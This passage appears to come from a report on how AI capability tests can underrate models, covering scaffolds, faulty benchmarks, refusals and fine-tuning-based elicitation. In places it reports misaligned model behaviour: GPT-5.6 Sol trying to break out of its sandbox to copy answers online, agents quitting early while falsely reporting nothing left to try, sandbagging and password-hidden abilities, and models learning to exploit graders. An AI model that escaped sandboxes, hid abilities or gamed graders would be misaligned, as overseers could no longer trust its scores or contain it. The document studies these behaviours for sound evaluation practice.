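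### Three scaffolds and five models

The ARC-AGI-3 and Olympiad results became famous because the differences were so large, so they may not be typical. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, set out to measure the effect with a plan registered in advance. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require browsing, reading files and several steps of work. Starace ran five models on 139 of them, from its two easier levels, with three attempts per question in each of three scaffolds:

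- *ReAct* is the plain loop described above, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.
- *Planner-Actor-Rater* splits the work between three roles, all played by the same model. One plans, one acts, and one reviews progress and can ask for changes.
- *Planner-then-executor* has the model write a full plan without tools and then carry it out.

The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder of the two levels. A software fault ended many of the Claude runs early. The first column counts those runs as wrong answers, and the second leaves them out.

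| Model | Gap, all runs (points) | Gap without the faulty runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus had the largest gap, with 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. But ReAct also ran with a different web tool and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds shared one set of tools. Opus did about equally well in those two, so the tools could account for much of the 28-point gap. Starace also left reasoning off for every model to save money, and the gaps might be different with it on.

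The two scaffolds with identical tools give a cleaner comparison. On the harder level, planner-then-executor was the best scaffold for Gemini, which solved 86% with it and 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater. On the easier level, the same scaffold was by far the worst for Haiku, which solved 23% with it and about 46% with its best scaffold. A tester who had tried only planner-then-executor would have badly underrated Haiku.

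More tool calls did not mean better results. On the harder level, agents in ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt on average, compared with about nine and six in the other two. When a tool call went wrong, the ReAct agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% for the others. Starace suggests that a reviewer or a written plan may help an agent get back on course, but the experiment didn't test this.

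#### Scaffolds across many benchmarks

Gundlach and colleagues looked at more benchmarks but had less control over the conditions. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. Most of these models ran in both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark.

In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so this saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress. Most of the specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. On one science benchmark, a scaffold that let models debug their own code made them cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, another specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt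 others.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that, after allowing for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. But all 18 models were frontier models from four developers, and the choice of model would have explained more if the data had included some much weaker ones. The specialised scaffolds may also be too closely tailored to their benchmarks to work as well elsewhere.

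Studies disagree on whether scaffolds change how models rank. Gundlach and colleagues found that they substantially reordered models on most benchmarks. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which scores were hard to predict from one scaffold to another but the ranking stayed stable. A tester who wants to know whether a task is possible at all needs the scores rather than the ranking, and both studies found that scores change with the scaffold.

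#### Agents that give up too soon

Some scaffolds help mainly by keeping an agent working. In experiments on optimisation tasks in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find out what kind of poem a hidden judge scored highly. It wrote prompts for a smaller model, which produced the poems, and it could get only a fixed number of scores from the judge. When that limit was high, the agent by default stopped well before reaching it.

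Changing the prompt and the scaffold together roughly doubled the agent's results. The new prompt included general advice on how to search and a statement that near-perfect scores were possible. The new scaffold replaced the agent with a fresh copy each time it tried to finish, and gave the copy its files and a summary. Cruder ways of forcing the agent to continue worked badly. When the scaffold rejected any answer until the agent had used 95% of its allowance, the agent wasted the rest on large batches of new poems from prompts it had already tested. When the scaffold responded only with an instruction to work harder, 13 of 15 runs ended with the agent still reporting that it had nothing left to try.

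All the tasks were of one unusual kind. Knowing that a near-perfect score is possible also helps, and someone with a real problem may not know this. But agents often fail by giving up, and a transcript that ends with "no further improvement is possible" is poor evidence of a limit.

### When a plain scaffold does just as well

Companies put a lot of effort into commercial scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so tests that use plainer scaffolds could badly underrate the models. METR, which mostly uses ReAct and its own scaffold, Triframe, checked this in February 2026. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose actions at each step, other copies rate them, and only the best-rated action goes ahead.

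METR compared the time horizons, the measure of task length from the previous section, of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. To judge the uncertainty, it recalculated the results many times on random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything Triframe, the plain scaffold, was better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

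METR checked whether the test had been unfair to the commercial products. It gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. It also read through failed runs and corrected some where the scoring program had rejected right answers because of stray spaces. The test may still have been unfair, because METR didn't use the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained specially for Codex, and because people normally use both products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering further help, though there was no user to reply.

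A METR study from March 2024 compared scaffolding with training by testing several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. The raw model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, solved about 5% of them in a simple scaffold. The version from June 2023 solved about 30% in the same scaffold. OpenAI's further training raised the score by 26 percentage points (before rounding), about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did.

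METR then put considerable effort into improving the scaffold. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and finally had the model propose eight actions at each step, with a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choosing the best. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With margins of about six points on each figure, the true gain could have been zero or well over eight points. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so METR warned that it is easy to reduce performance by accident.

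These results conflict less with those from ARC-AGI-3 than they seem to. METR started with scaffolds that already worked and gained little by making them more elaborate. ARC Prize's standard setup lacked something the models rely on, and restoring it made a large difference. If this reading is right, a tester should make sure that the agent can remember its work, use its tools and see the results before trying more elaborate designs. This doesn't explain why Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, whereas METR found no advantage. The two studies used different tasks and compared Claude Code with different scaffolds, and nobody has yet run both comparisons under the same conditions.

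Researchers have also tried to put such gains on one scale. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues introduced the *compute-equivalent gain*, which Epoch AI, one of the organisations involved, defines as the extra training that would produce the same improvement. If *P*(*C*) is the score of a model trained with an amount of computing *C*, and *P*′(*C*) is its score with an added technique, the gain is the number *k* for which

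*P*(*kC*) = *P*′(*C*)

Davidson and colleagues surveyed tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and better data for fine-tuning. A technique with a gain of 5 improves a model as much as training it with five times the computing. Typical gains were between 5 and 30, and the one-off cost was always less than a tenth of the cost of the original training. The figures come from benchmarks that suited each technique and from models that are now very old, so they are a poor guide to today's scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues were nonetheless early to point out that other people can keep improving a model after its training is finished.

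### Who supplied the solution

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still object that an engineer who writes a clever enough program has solved the problem without much help from the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of this objection because several teams ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games and gave it increasing amounts of help.

| Setup | What people added | Score |
|---|---|---|
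| ARC Prize's standard setup | A minimal interface | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Memory of earlier reasoning | 38.3% |
| Jeremy Berman's setup | A place to write and run code | 73.7% |
| Schema, by Zeng and colleagues | A method for working out a game | 95.4% |

The steps aren't perfectly comparable, because the teams used different reasoning settings. Schema also replayed every game that scored under 80, using more reasoning, and kept the better result. Still, none of the first three setups includes guidance on how to play. Berman, an independent developer, gave the model a coding tool, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Opus 5 wrote 269 programs in the same setup, including working simulators of nine of the games, and scored 96.2% for about $540. The model chose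 and built these tools itself, so it deserves the credit for the solution.

Part of the jump from Opus 5's official 30.2% comes from the easier public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores on the standard setup, 13.3% and 7.8%, suggest this part is small.

Schema is harder to judge. Its designers tell the model to write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. These instructions contain human insight, but they are general advice about learning and don't give the answer to any game. The check from the section on prompts also applies to scaffolds: whether someone who doesn't know the answers could write the scaffold once and use it on new questions. Schema's designers could study the public games, so a convincing test would need games they had never seen.

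A scaffold can even supply the solution. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small and fast model, scored 96.4% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This is good evidence that Gemini can follow a manual, but almost no evidence that it can work out an unfamiliar game, which is what the test is meant to measure. The two models together did work out the games, though, so the result is still evidence against the claim that no AI system can.

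Another way to check whether a scaffold contains the solution is to run a different model in it. If it does, a weaker model should do nearly as well. In Berman's setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22 points lower than Opus 5 and needed about three times as many actions, so a good part of the ability must lie in the model. The logs also need checking for attempts to copy answers. In seven of its 25 sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break out of the sandbox and look for answers online. It had no connection, but in a less careful test it might have got a high score by copying.

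How much human help is acceptable depends on the claim. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no code interpreter, so scores from agents that write their own software can't be fairly compared with human scores. That doesn't matter to a company that wants a job done. An engineer who spends a week building a scaffold that then processes a million invoices has automated the work, even if the scaffold is full of the engineer's own ideas. If every new invoice needed another week of engineering, the work would not be automated.

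## Faulty tests, refusals and held-back abilities

Better tools and memory can't raise a model's score if the test marks its correct answers wrong. A model can also score zero because it declined the task, or because the prompt didn't bring out an ability it has.

### Errors in answer keys, graders and software

The simplest fault in a test is a wrong answer key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 12 models 5,406 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the broad knowledge test mentioned earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the key was wrong on 63 of 69 disputed questions, and in 61 cases the models' shared answer was correct. When many models gave the same "wrong" answer to these questions, the cause was usually a bad key rather than a shared weakness.

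*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this pattern to find errors. Like the ECI, it fits a curve that relates a model's ability to its chance of being marked correct. That chance normally rises with ability, but it falls when the answer key is wrong, because stronger models are more likely to give the right answer and be marked wrong. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

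Translating a benchmark can also introduce errors by changing which answer is right. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic model, reports an audit of 69,168 benchmark questions that removed 5.3% of them. The share ranged from 0.6% in one benchmark to 18.2% in another. Reviewers checked only questions that at least one strong model had got wrong, so they couldn't catch a wrong answer key that every model matched. An audit like this tends to raise scores, because it removes undeserved failures but leaves undeserved successes.

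A grader can also reject a correct answer because of its form. A program that expects sin *x* cos *x* may not accept ½ sin 2*x*, which is the same thing. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade physics benchmarks and sort each apparent failure into one of three groups:

- *Model error*: the problem and reference solution are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- *Grader error*: the model's answer is right, but the grader rejects it.
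- *Benchmark error*: the problem is ambiguous or lacks a necessary assumption, or the reference solution is wrong.

After regrading, the study concluded that the leading physics benchmarks were nearly saturated, meaning that the best models answered almost every question correctly. Models can also lose marks for formatting, as GPT-4 did with the programs described in the section on prompts.

Sometimes the software that runs the test is broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the group leaves out 16 of that benchmark's 500 programming problems because they don't run reliably on its computers. Some of their tests need a network connection, for example, and some projects don't work with the software versions listed for them. Leaving out these problems hardly changes the overall score (59.8% instead of 59.9% for GPT-5 Mini), but anyone who judged a model by one of them could be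 misled.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a bug report or request in a real software project. The model sees the report and the code, and changes the code. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, and the model succeeds only if its code passes every test. OpenAI released the "Verified" version in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems to pick out 500 good ones.

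Many faults got through anyway. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow (they require details the task doesn't mention) | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide (they check features the task doesn't ask for) | 26 | 18.8% |
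| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

In one problem with narrow tests, the model had to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Another problem had wide tests. It came from a code change that had fixed three bugs, and the tests checked all three even though the task described only one.

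The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark, or somewhat more if any of the other 362 are also flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the remaining failures were weak evidence of what AI couldn't do.

A model may still pass flawed tests if it saw the solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes.

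OpenAI benefits when people blame the test rather than the model, so an outside check is useful. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had the projects' maintainers review 31 patches for 27 problems. They found only one problem on which the automatic grader had rejected a valid patch. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The maintainers also judged patches by whether they would accept them into the project, which is a stricter standard than whether they work. OpenAI's and METR's results can therefore both be right, but METR's is a reason not to assume that most rejected patches are good.

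In February OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its endorsement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, found that overly lenient tests were the most common fault. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests included an email address. Faulty tests can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

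These faults also affect the token-budget results described earlier. Extra tokens barely raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro, and many runs ended after a model repeated the same answer. Some of those models may have been stuck, but a model that kept submitting a correct answer to a broken test would look the same.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute over a faulty test began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent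 unless the actor's own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to about zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size they wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

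#### Puzzles with no solution

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. A boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across under these rules, but the scoring program still recorded a failure. By the first section's formula, that failure is no evidence, because a perfect solver would also score zero.

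Apple's revised paper drops these puzzles, although it calls them "less suitable" rather than impossible. It still reports failures on the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves. Models sometimes broke a rule as early as the fourth move, and no fault in the test explains this.

Other models could do it, however. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, ten times each. It had little trouble with any version that used a boat for two, the size Apple used for three pairs. It also reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The remaining failure with three pairs is therefore evidence about the models Apple tested, not about reasoning models in general.

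#### Answers that were too long

Lawsen also argued that solutions to the larger Hanoi puzzles didn't fit within the 64,000-token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution needs roughly 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution needs 82,000. Apple has since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

But the models were already failing at about 8 disks, where listing the moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen argues that they cut long answers short, and he quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early can't explain the typical failure in Apple's data, where the first wrong move with 8 disks came around move 40 or 50 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no answers cut off by length in puzzles of up to 8 disks. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at about 8 disks when Dellibarda Varela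 and colleagues asked for only a fixed number of moves at a time.

When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that models may remember. Shojaee and colleagues reply that allowing code would defeat the purpose, like letting students use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. Their objection is fair if the claim is about reasoning without tools, but a test without tools can't show that AI can't solve the puzzle.

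#### Planning and carrying out the plan

Apple's most interesting surviving result is that the models did no better when the prompt contained the standard recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi. They evidently had trouble carrying out a long procedure, even when they didn't have to discover it. Apple reports the same for the checkers puzzle, but that prompt gave only a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to do most of the work of finding a solution.

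A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors build up as a repetitive task gets longer, until one is large enough to change the output. Their formula for accuracy, *a*, depends on the length of the task, *c*, a noise rate, *r*, and the number of ways to go wrong, *q*. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to:

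*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

With an invented noise rate of 0.00001, this gives:

| Length of task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 67% |
| 500 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 10% |

Accuracy falls from nearly perfect to very poor even though the noise rate stays the same. The general formula fit most of the results from about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, but it failed completely in one case.

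If execution is the problem, splitting up the work should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split up a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. Models handled one step at a time, with voting to catch mistakes, and the system finished without an error. This refutes the claim that no system built on language models can carry out so long a solution. It doesn't show that a model would organise the work that way by itself, because people designed the division into steps.

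Voting doesn't always work, because a model can make the same mistake again and again. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for the checkers puzzle and found that such repeated errors were concentrated in a few hard steps. These steps mostly differed between models, so they were probably not a basic feature of the puzzle. When it also looked several moves ahead, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves. The models Apple tested had collapsed at four on each side, or 24 moves, though without this help.

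Apple correctly found that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at writing out long sequences of moves without tools. The later results do not support the idea of a fundamental barrier.

### What transcripts reveal

Most of these causes look the same in a table of scores, but a reader can usually tell them apart from the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and what the software returned.

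| What the transcript shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An illegal move early in the solution | Model error |
| "I'll stop here", or an answer that breaks off | Length |
| The right result in another notation | Grader error |
| A test that fails because it imports a name the task never gave | Benchmark error |
| A missing package or network error | Broken environment |
| A statement that the model won't help | Refusal |

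In one of Apple's transcripts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a real mistake on a River Crossing puzzle with two pairs. It sent both actors across and then saw a rule violation where there was none, since both agents were still on the starting bank. The boat was large enough for the puzzle to be solvable, so this was a failure of reasoning.

Transcripts also reveal false successes, as with the parameter that GPT-5.2 remembered from release notes. They explain less reliably why a model did something, because its written reasoning doesn't always match its final answer. Facts that can be checked, such as whether a move was legal or a package was missing, are safer evidence.

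### Refusals

A model may decline a task because its developer trained it to avoid harm, or a separate filter may block the request before the model answers. Many scoring programs give a zero in either case. That zero is evidence about the developer's rules, and perhaps about how badly the model or filter applies them, but hardly about the model's ability.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 chemistry tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures and 57% (40 of 70) if they are left out. The 57% figure may be too high or too low, because the refused tasks may be harder or easier than the others. The test shows only that the model would have solved between 40 and 70 of the tasks if it had tried them all. Readers can see this range only if refusals are reported separately.

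Refusals can also distort comparisons. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing scores 25%, while a model that refuses every question scores zero. A model that knows a lot of chemistry could therefore rank below one that knows none and guesses. A score well below chance is a good reason to check the model's answers for refusals.

How to count a refusal depends on the question. A pharmacist who asks about a dangerous drug interaction and gets no answer has a product that failed, whatever the reason. Someone assessing whether criminals could misuse the model shouldn't take any comfort from the zero, because they may find a way around the refusal. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which they have trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. (Some products send a sensitive request to a weaker model instead, as described in the section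 on free and paid versions.)

### Abilities that appear after fine-tuning

Sometimes a model attempts a task and fails under every prompt, but succeeds after fine-tuning. This can happen if its training taught it to do something other than give its best answer, such as imitate a typical internet comment. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can bring out abilities that prompting can't.

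It is hard to tell whether the training drew out an ability or taught a new one, but the number of examples helps. Suppose a model scores 25% on four-option chemistry questions, the same as guessing. A tester fine-tunes it on 100 questions with their correct answers, and it then scores 80% on 1,000 new questions about other reactions. The 100 answers, each a letter from A to D, hold at most 200 bits of information, about as much as 25 characters of plain text. The questions themselves add some facts, but far fewer than the model would need to answer the new ones, so it must already have known most of the chemistry.

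The conclusion would be much weaker with 100,000 examples, or if the new questions tested the same facts as the training questions. METR's comparison of GPT-4 versions, described in the previous section, has this problem because OpenAI's further training was extensive and may have taught the model new abilities as well as drawn out abilities it already had.

#### Training a model on its own answers

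Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the teacher altogether by fine-tuning models on answers they had produced themselves. One task was to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. The method starts by labelling a few examples at random, typically eight. It then adds and revises labels one at a time to raise a score:

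score = *α* × (how well the labels predict each other) − (number of contradictions)

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels reflect one concept the model already has. The second term penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem as correct. The constant *α* sets the balance between the two terms. The last step is to fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

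Before this training, the models often did no better than chance. Afterwards they did as well as models trained on the correct labels, on both the mathematics task and a test of common misconceptions. The training used no correct labels, so it can't have taught the models the answers. The equal results also suggest that training on the correct labels mainly drew out knowledge already in the models.

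Wen and colleagues included a test that their method should fail. They made pairs of poems and decided, without telling the model, that the better poem was the one containing the word "sun". The method did no better than chance, since the model could not have known this preference. Training on the true labels could have taught the model the rule, but any gain would then have come from teaching rather than from an ability it already had. All the tasks in the study involved choosing between labels, so the results may not carry over to long pieces of work.

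#### Models with a known hidden ability

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability the tests have missed. *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, avoided this problem by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers knew what each model could do, so they could measure how much of the hidden ability a tester would recover without the password.

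The paper compared prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which alters the signals inside a model while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability but steering didn't. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models that hid it most robustly. Combining methods also seemed to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever testers can do it.

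The results matter beyond the laboratory because models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

### When fine-tuning fails too

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examines how much a developer can conclude when a model still fails after fine-tuning. Redwood is more worried about "boring failures" of the training than about a model that cleverly resists it.

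One such failure is having too few examples. Good demonstrations of a difficult task are expensive because people have to write them, and a handful may not be enough. A model can learn to stop refusing from very few examples, because "do not refuse" is a simple rule, but an ability that depends on many steps working together may need far more.

The demonstrations may also be poor, and a model that copies people can't learn to do better than they did. Or they may show a way of working that doesn't suit the model. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to work like the experts could have made them worse.

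Reinforcement learning works without demonstrations, but it needs a reliable way to score attempts. If human graders can't recognise excellent work, training won't favour it, and the model may learn to exploit the graders' mistakes instead. The model also has to come across a good strategy before training can reward it, which may never happen on a task with a great many possible strategies. Redwood Research adds that current training methods may be unable to produce some abilities at all, such as learning from weeks of experience on a job.

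Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities can't show how often this happens. *The Elicitation Game* tested models whose abilities the researchers had hidden themselves, and ordinary underperformance may work differently. The researchers could also check only whether fine-tuning recovered an ability they had already seen. If a model had a greater ability that nobody had observed, such an experiment would not show that fine-tuning had missed it.

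A failure after fine-tuning should still count for more than a failure after prompting alone. In the first section's example, a failure of the strong setup lowered the estimated chance that the task was feasible from 50% to about 9%. If careful fine-tuning halved the share of feasible tasks that this setup missed, from 10% to 5%, the estimate would fall to just under 5%. Fine-tuning on badly chosen examples might not reduce that share at all, so fine-tuning also needs a positive control on a model known to have the ability.

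## How to test and report before saying that AI cannot do a task

A tester can make a claim that AI cannot do something much harder to dispute by taking nine fairly ordinary steps. To make them concrete, suppose that an archivist wants to know whether AI can transcribe handwritten parish registers from the 1700s. (The archivist and the figures are invented.)

1. Write down the claim, with a date and a pass mark. The archivist might write: "As of December 2026, no AI on public sale transcribes these pages with fewer than 2% of the words wrong, at up to $5 a page." Someone who chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can always put it just above the best score.

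2. Check that the task can be done and that the grader accepts good answers. The archivist asks two experienced colleagues to transcribe the same ten pages separately. If they disagree on 4% of the words, any transcription, even a perfect one, will differ from at least one of theirs on 2% or more, so the pass mark is too strict. Running a colleague's transcription through the scoring program is also worthwhile, because the program may reject old spellings or different line breaks.

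3. Test the strongest current models from at least three developers, since one company's models may share a weakness that others don't have. A general ranking such as the ECI is a reasonable place to start. But this task depends on vision, so a benchmark of reading images would be a better guide.

4. Give each model a strong setup. The archivist tries a high reasoning setting and a lower one, because more reasoning occasionally makes results worse, and adds a tool for enlarging parts of the image. To set the token limit, the archivist doubles it on a few pages until two doublings in a row bring no improvement. With a lower limit, the test might measure the limit rather than the model.

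5. Choose the prompt and settings on separate items. With 50 pages, the archivist could use ten for this and keep 40 for the test. If a model then passes, the archivist knows that it can read new pages, and not just the ones used to improve the prompt.

6. Make enough attempts, mostly on different items. If a model fails on all 40 test pages, and the archivist drew them at random, its average success rate on the registers is probably below about 7%. Forty attempts at one page would reveal nothing about the others. Repeating a few pages is still useful, to see how much the results vary by chance.

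7. Read the transcripts of the failures. A misread surname is evidence about the model's ability. A refusal is not, and neither is a page that the software shrank until nobody could have read it. The archivist should fix such problems where possible and run those pages again.

8. Look for anyone who has already succeeded. The places to search are leaderboards, developers' announcements, recent preprints and specialised software, since a program built only to read old handwriting is also AI. The archivist should try any reported success on the test pages. One that holds up refutes the claim.

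9. Keep the test and repeat it when better models appear. With the pages, prompts and scoring program saved, this may take an afternoon. The archivist should keep the test pages and their transcriptions offline, so that later models can't learn the answers in training.

### A cheap version

A researcher with little money should start with the search in step 8, which takes time but no money, and then try a few items once each with the strongest model they can afford, using high reasoning and the right tools. If the model succeeds and the success is real, the claim that AI cannot do the task is false and the researcher can stop. Paying for more models and more attempts is worthwhile only if the model fails.

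Even the next stage is cheap for short questions. Gemini 4 Carbon costs 24 cents a question, as calculated earlier, so putting 20 questions to three similarly priced models would cost about $14. If a model failed on all 20 questions in a random sample, its average success rate on questions of that kind would probably be below about 14%.

Two steps take almost no effort but are easy to skip: reading every failed answer, which is quick when there are only 60, and limiting the conclusion to what the test covered. A researcher who can afford to test only one small model can still publish a sound result about that model.

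### What to report

Readers can judge a failure only if they know how the tester produced it. Gringras and Salahshoor found in their audit that few papers give enough detail, and they propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Existing standards for reporting medical AI cover clinical trials, prediction models and diagnostic studies, but Gringras and Salahshoor say that none covers the most common kind of test, in which researchers try an existing model on a task.

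| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| The model | 1. Exact version; 2. Provider and means of access; 3. Dates of the test |
| Its place among other models | 4. Tier, and the reason for choosing it; 5. Capability frame; 6. What the researchers compared it with |
| The setup | 7. Reasoning on or off; 8. Amount of reasoning; 9. Tools and search; 10. Scaffold; 11. Prompting |
| The results | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. Whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

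Items 1, 5 and 7 are the core items, and Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it lacks any of them. The *capability frame* in item 5 is the group of models that the conclusion covers, such as frontier models, the models that people deploy, or one tier of models. The frame has to fit the model in item 1. A paper that tested gpt-5.4-mini could draw conclusions about cheap models in everyday use, but would fail item 5 if it drew conclusions about frontier models.

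The core items correspond to three ways in which an abstract can mislead: an old or small model, a conclusion that is too broad, and a weak setup. Reasoning represents the setup because most papers since 2024 don't report it. (Item 7 doesn't apply to models without a reasoning mode.)

All three items fit in about two sentences, or 500 characters, because each is a single fact. The exact name of a model usually gives away its tier, so the tier needs no separate explanation. A methods section might read:

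"We tested gpt-5.4-mini through OpenAI's API from 3 to 7 June 2026, with reasoning turned off. We chose it as a low-cost model that a clinic might use, and our conclusions do not extend to the most capable models available at the time."

This example also gives the dates, which are not in the core. They should be, because without them readers can't tell which better models the researchers could have used. The full specification of VERSIO-AI, a separate document, has a different rule for rejecting papers, based on the model version and the date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The checklist is still a proposal, and they expect comments to change items 5 and 12 in particular.

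None of the 13 titles mentions a limit on the total tokens, time or money for a run, or a check that the grader is sound. A tight limit or a faulty grader can make a model appear to fail at a task it can do, so a paper that reports a failure should also report any such limits and how researchers checked the grader. Researchers can also complete the whole checklist and still use a poor prompt, because the checklist shows readers how a test was done but doesn't ensure that it was done well.

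### How much a tester can conclude

Each conclusion in this table needs the evidence in its own row and in all the rows above it.

| Conclusion | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This model failed this task in this setup on this date." | A saved transcript, and a check that the answer really was wrong |
| "This model rarely or never does this task in this setup." | Enough attempts, such as 30 failures in a row for a success rate below about 10% |
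| "We could not get this model to do this task." | Several prompts and reasoning settings, suitable tools, a budget at which scores have stopped rising, and failures that the tester has read |
| "None of the leading models we tried could do this task." | The same effort with current frontier models from several developers |
| "No public system that we tried or could find does this task." | A search for reported successes, including specialised software and unusual scaffolds |

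Most published failures support the first or second conclusion, but headlines usually make a stronger claim than the last. "AI cannot do this" isn't in the table because no number of tests could establish it. Showing that would take an argument that covers systems nobody has tried, such as a proof that the task is impossible or that the input lacks the information needed to solve it.

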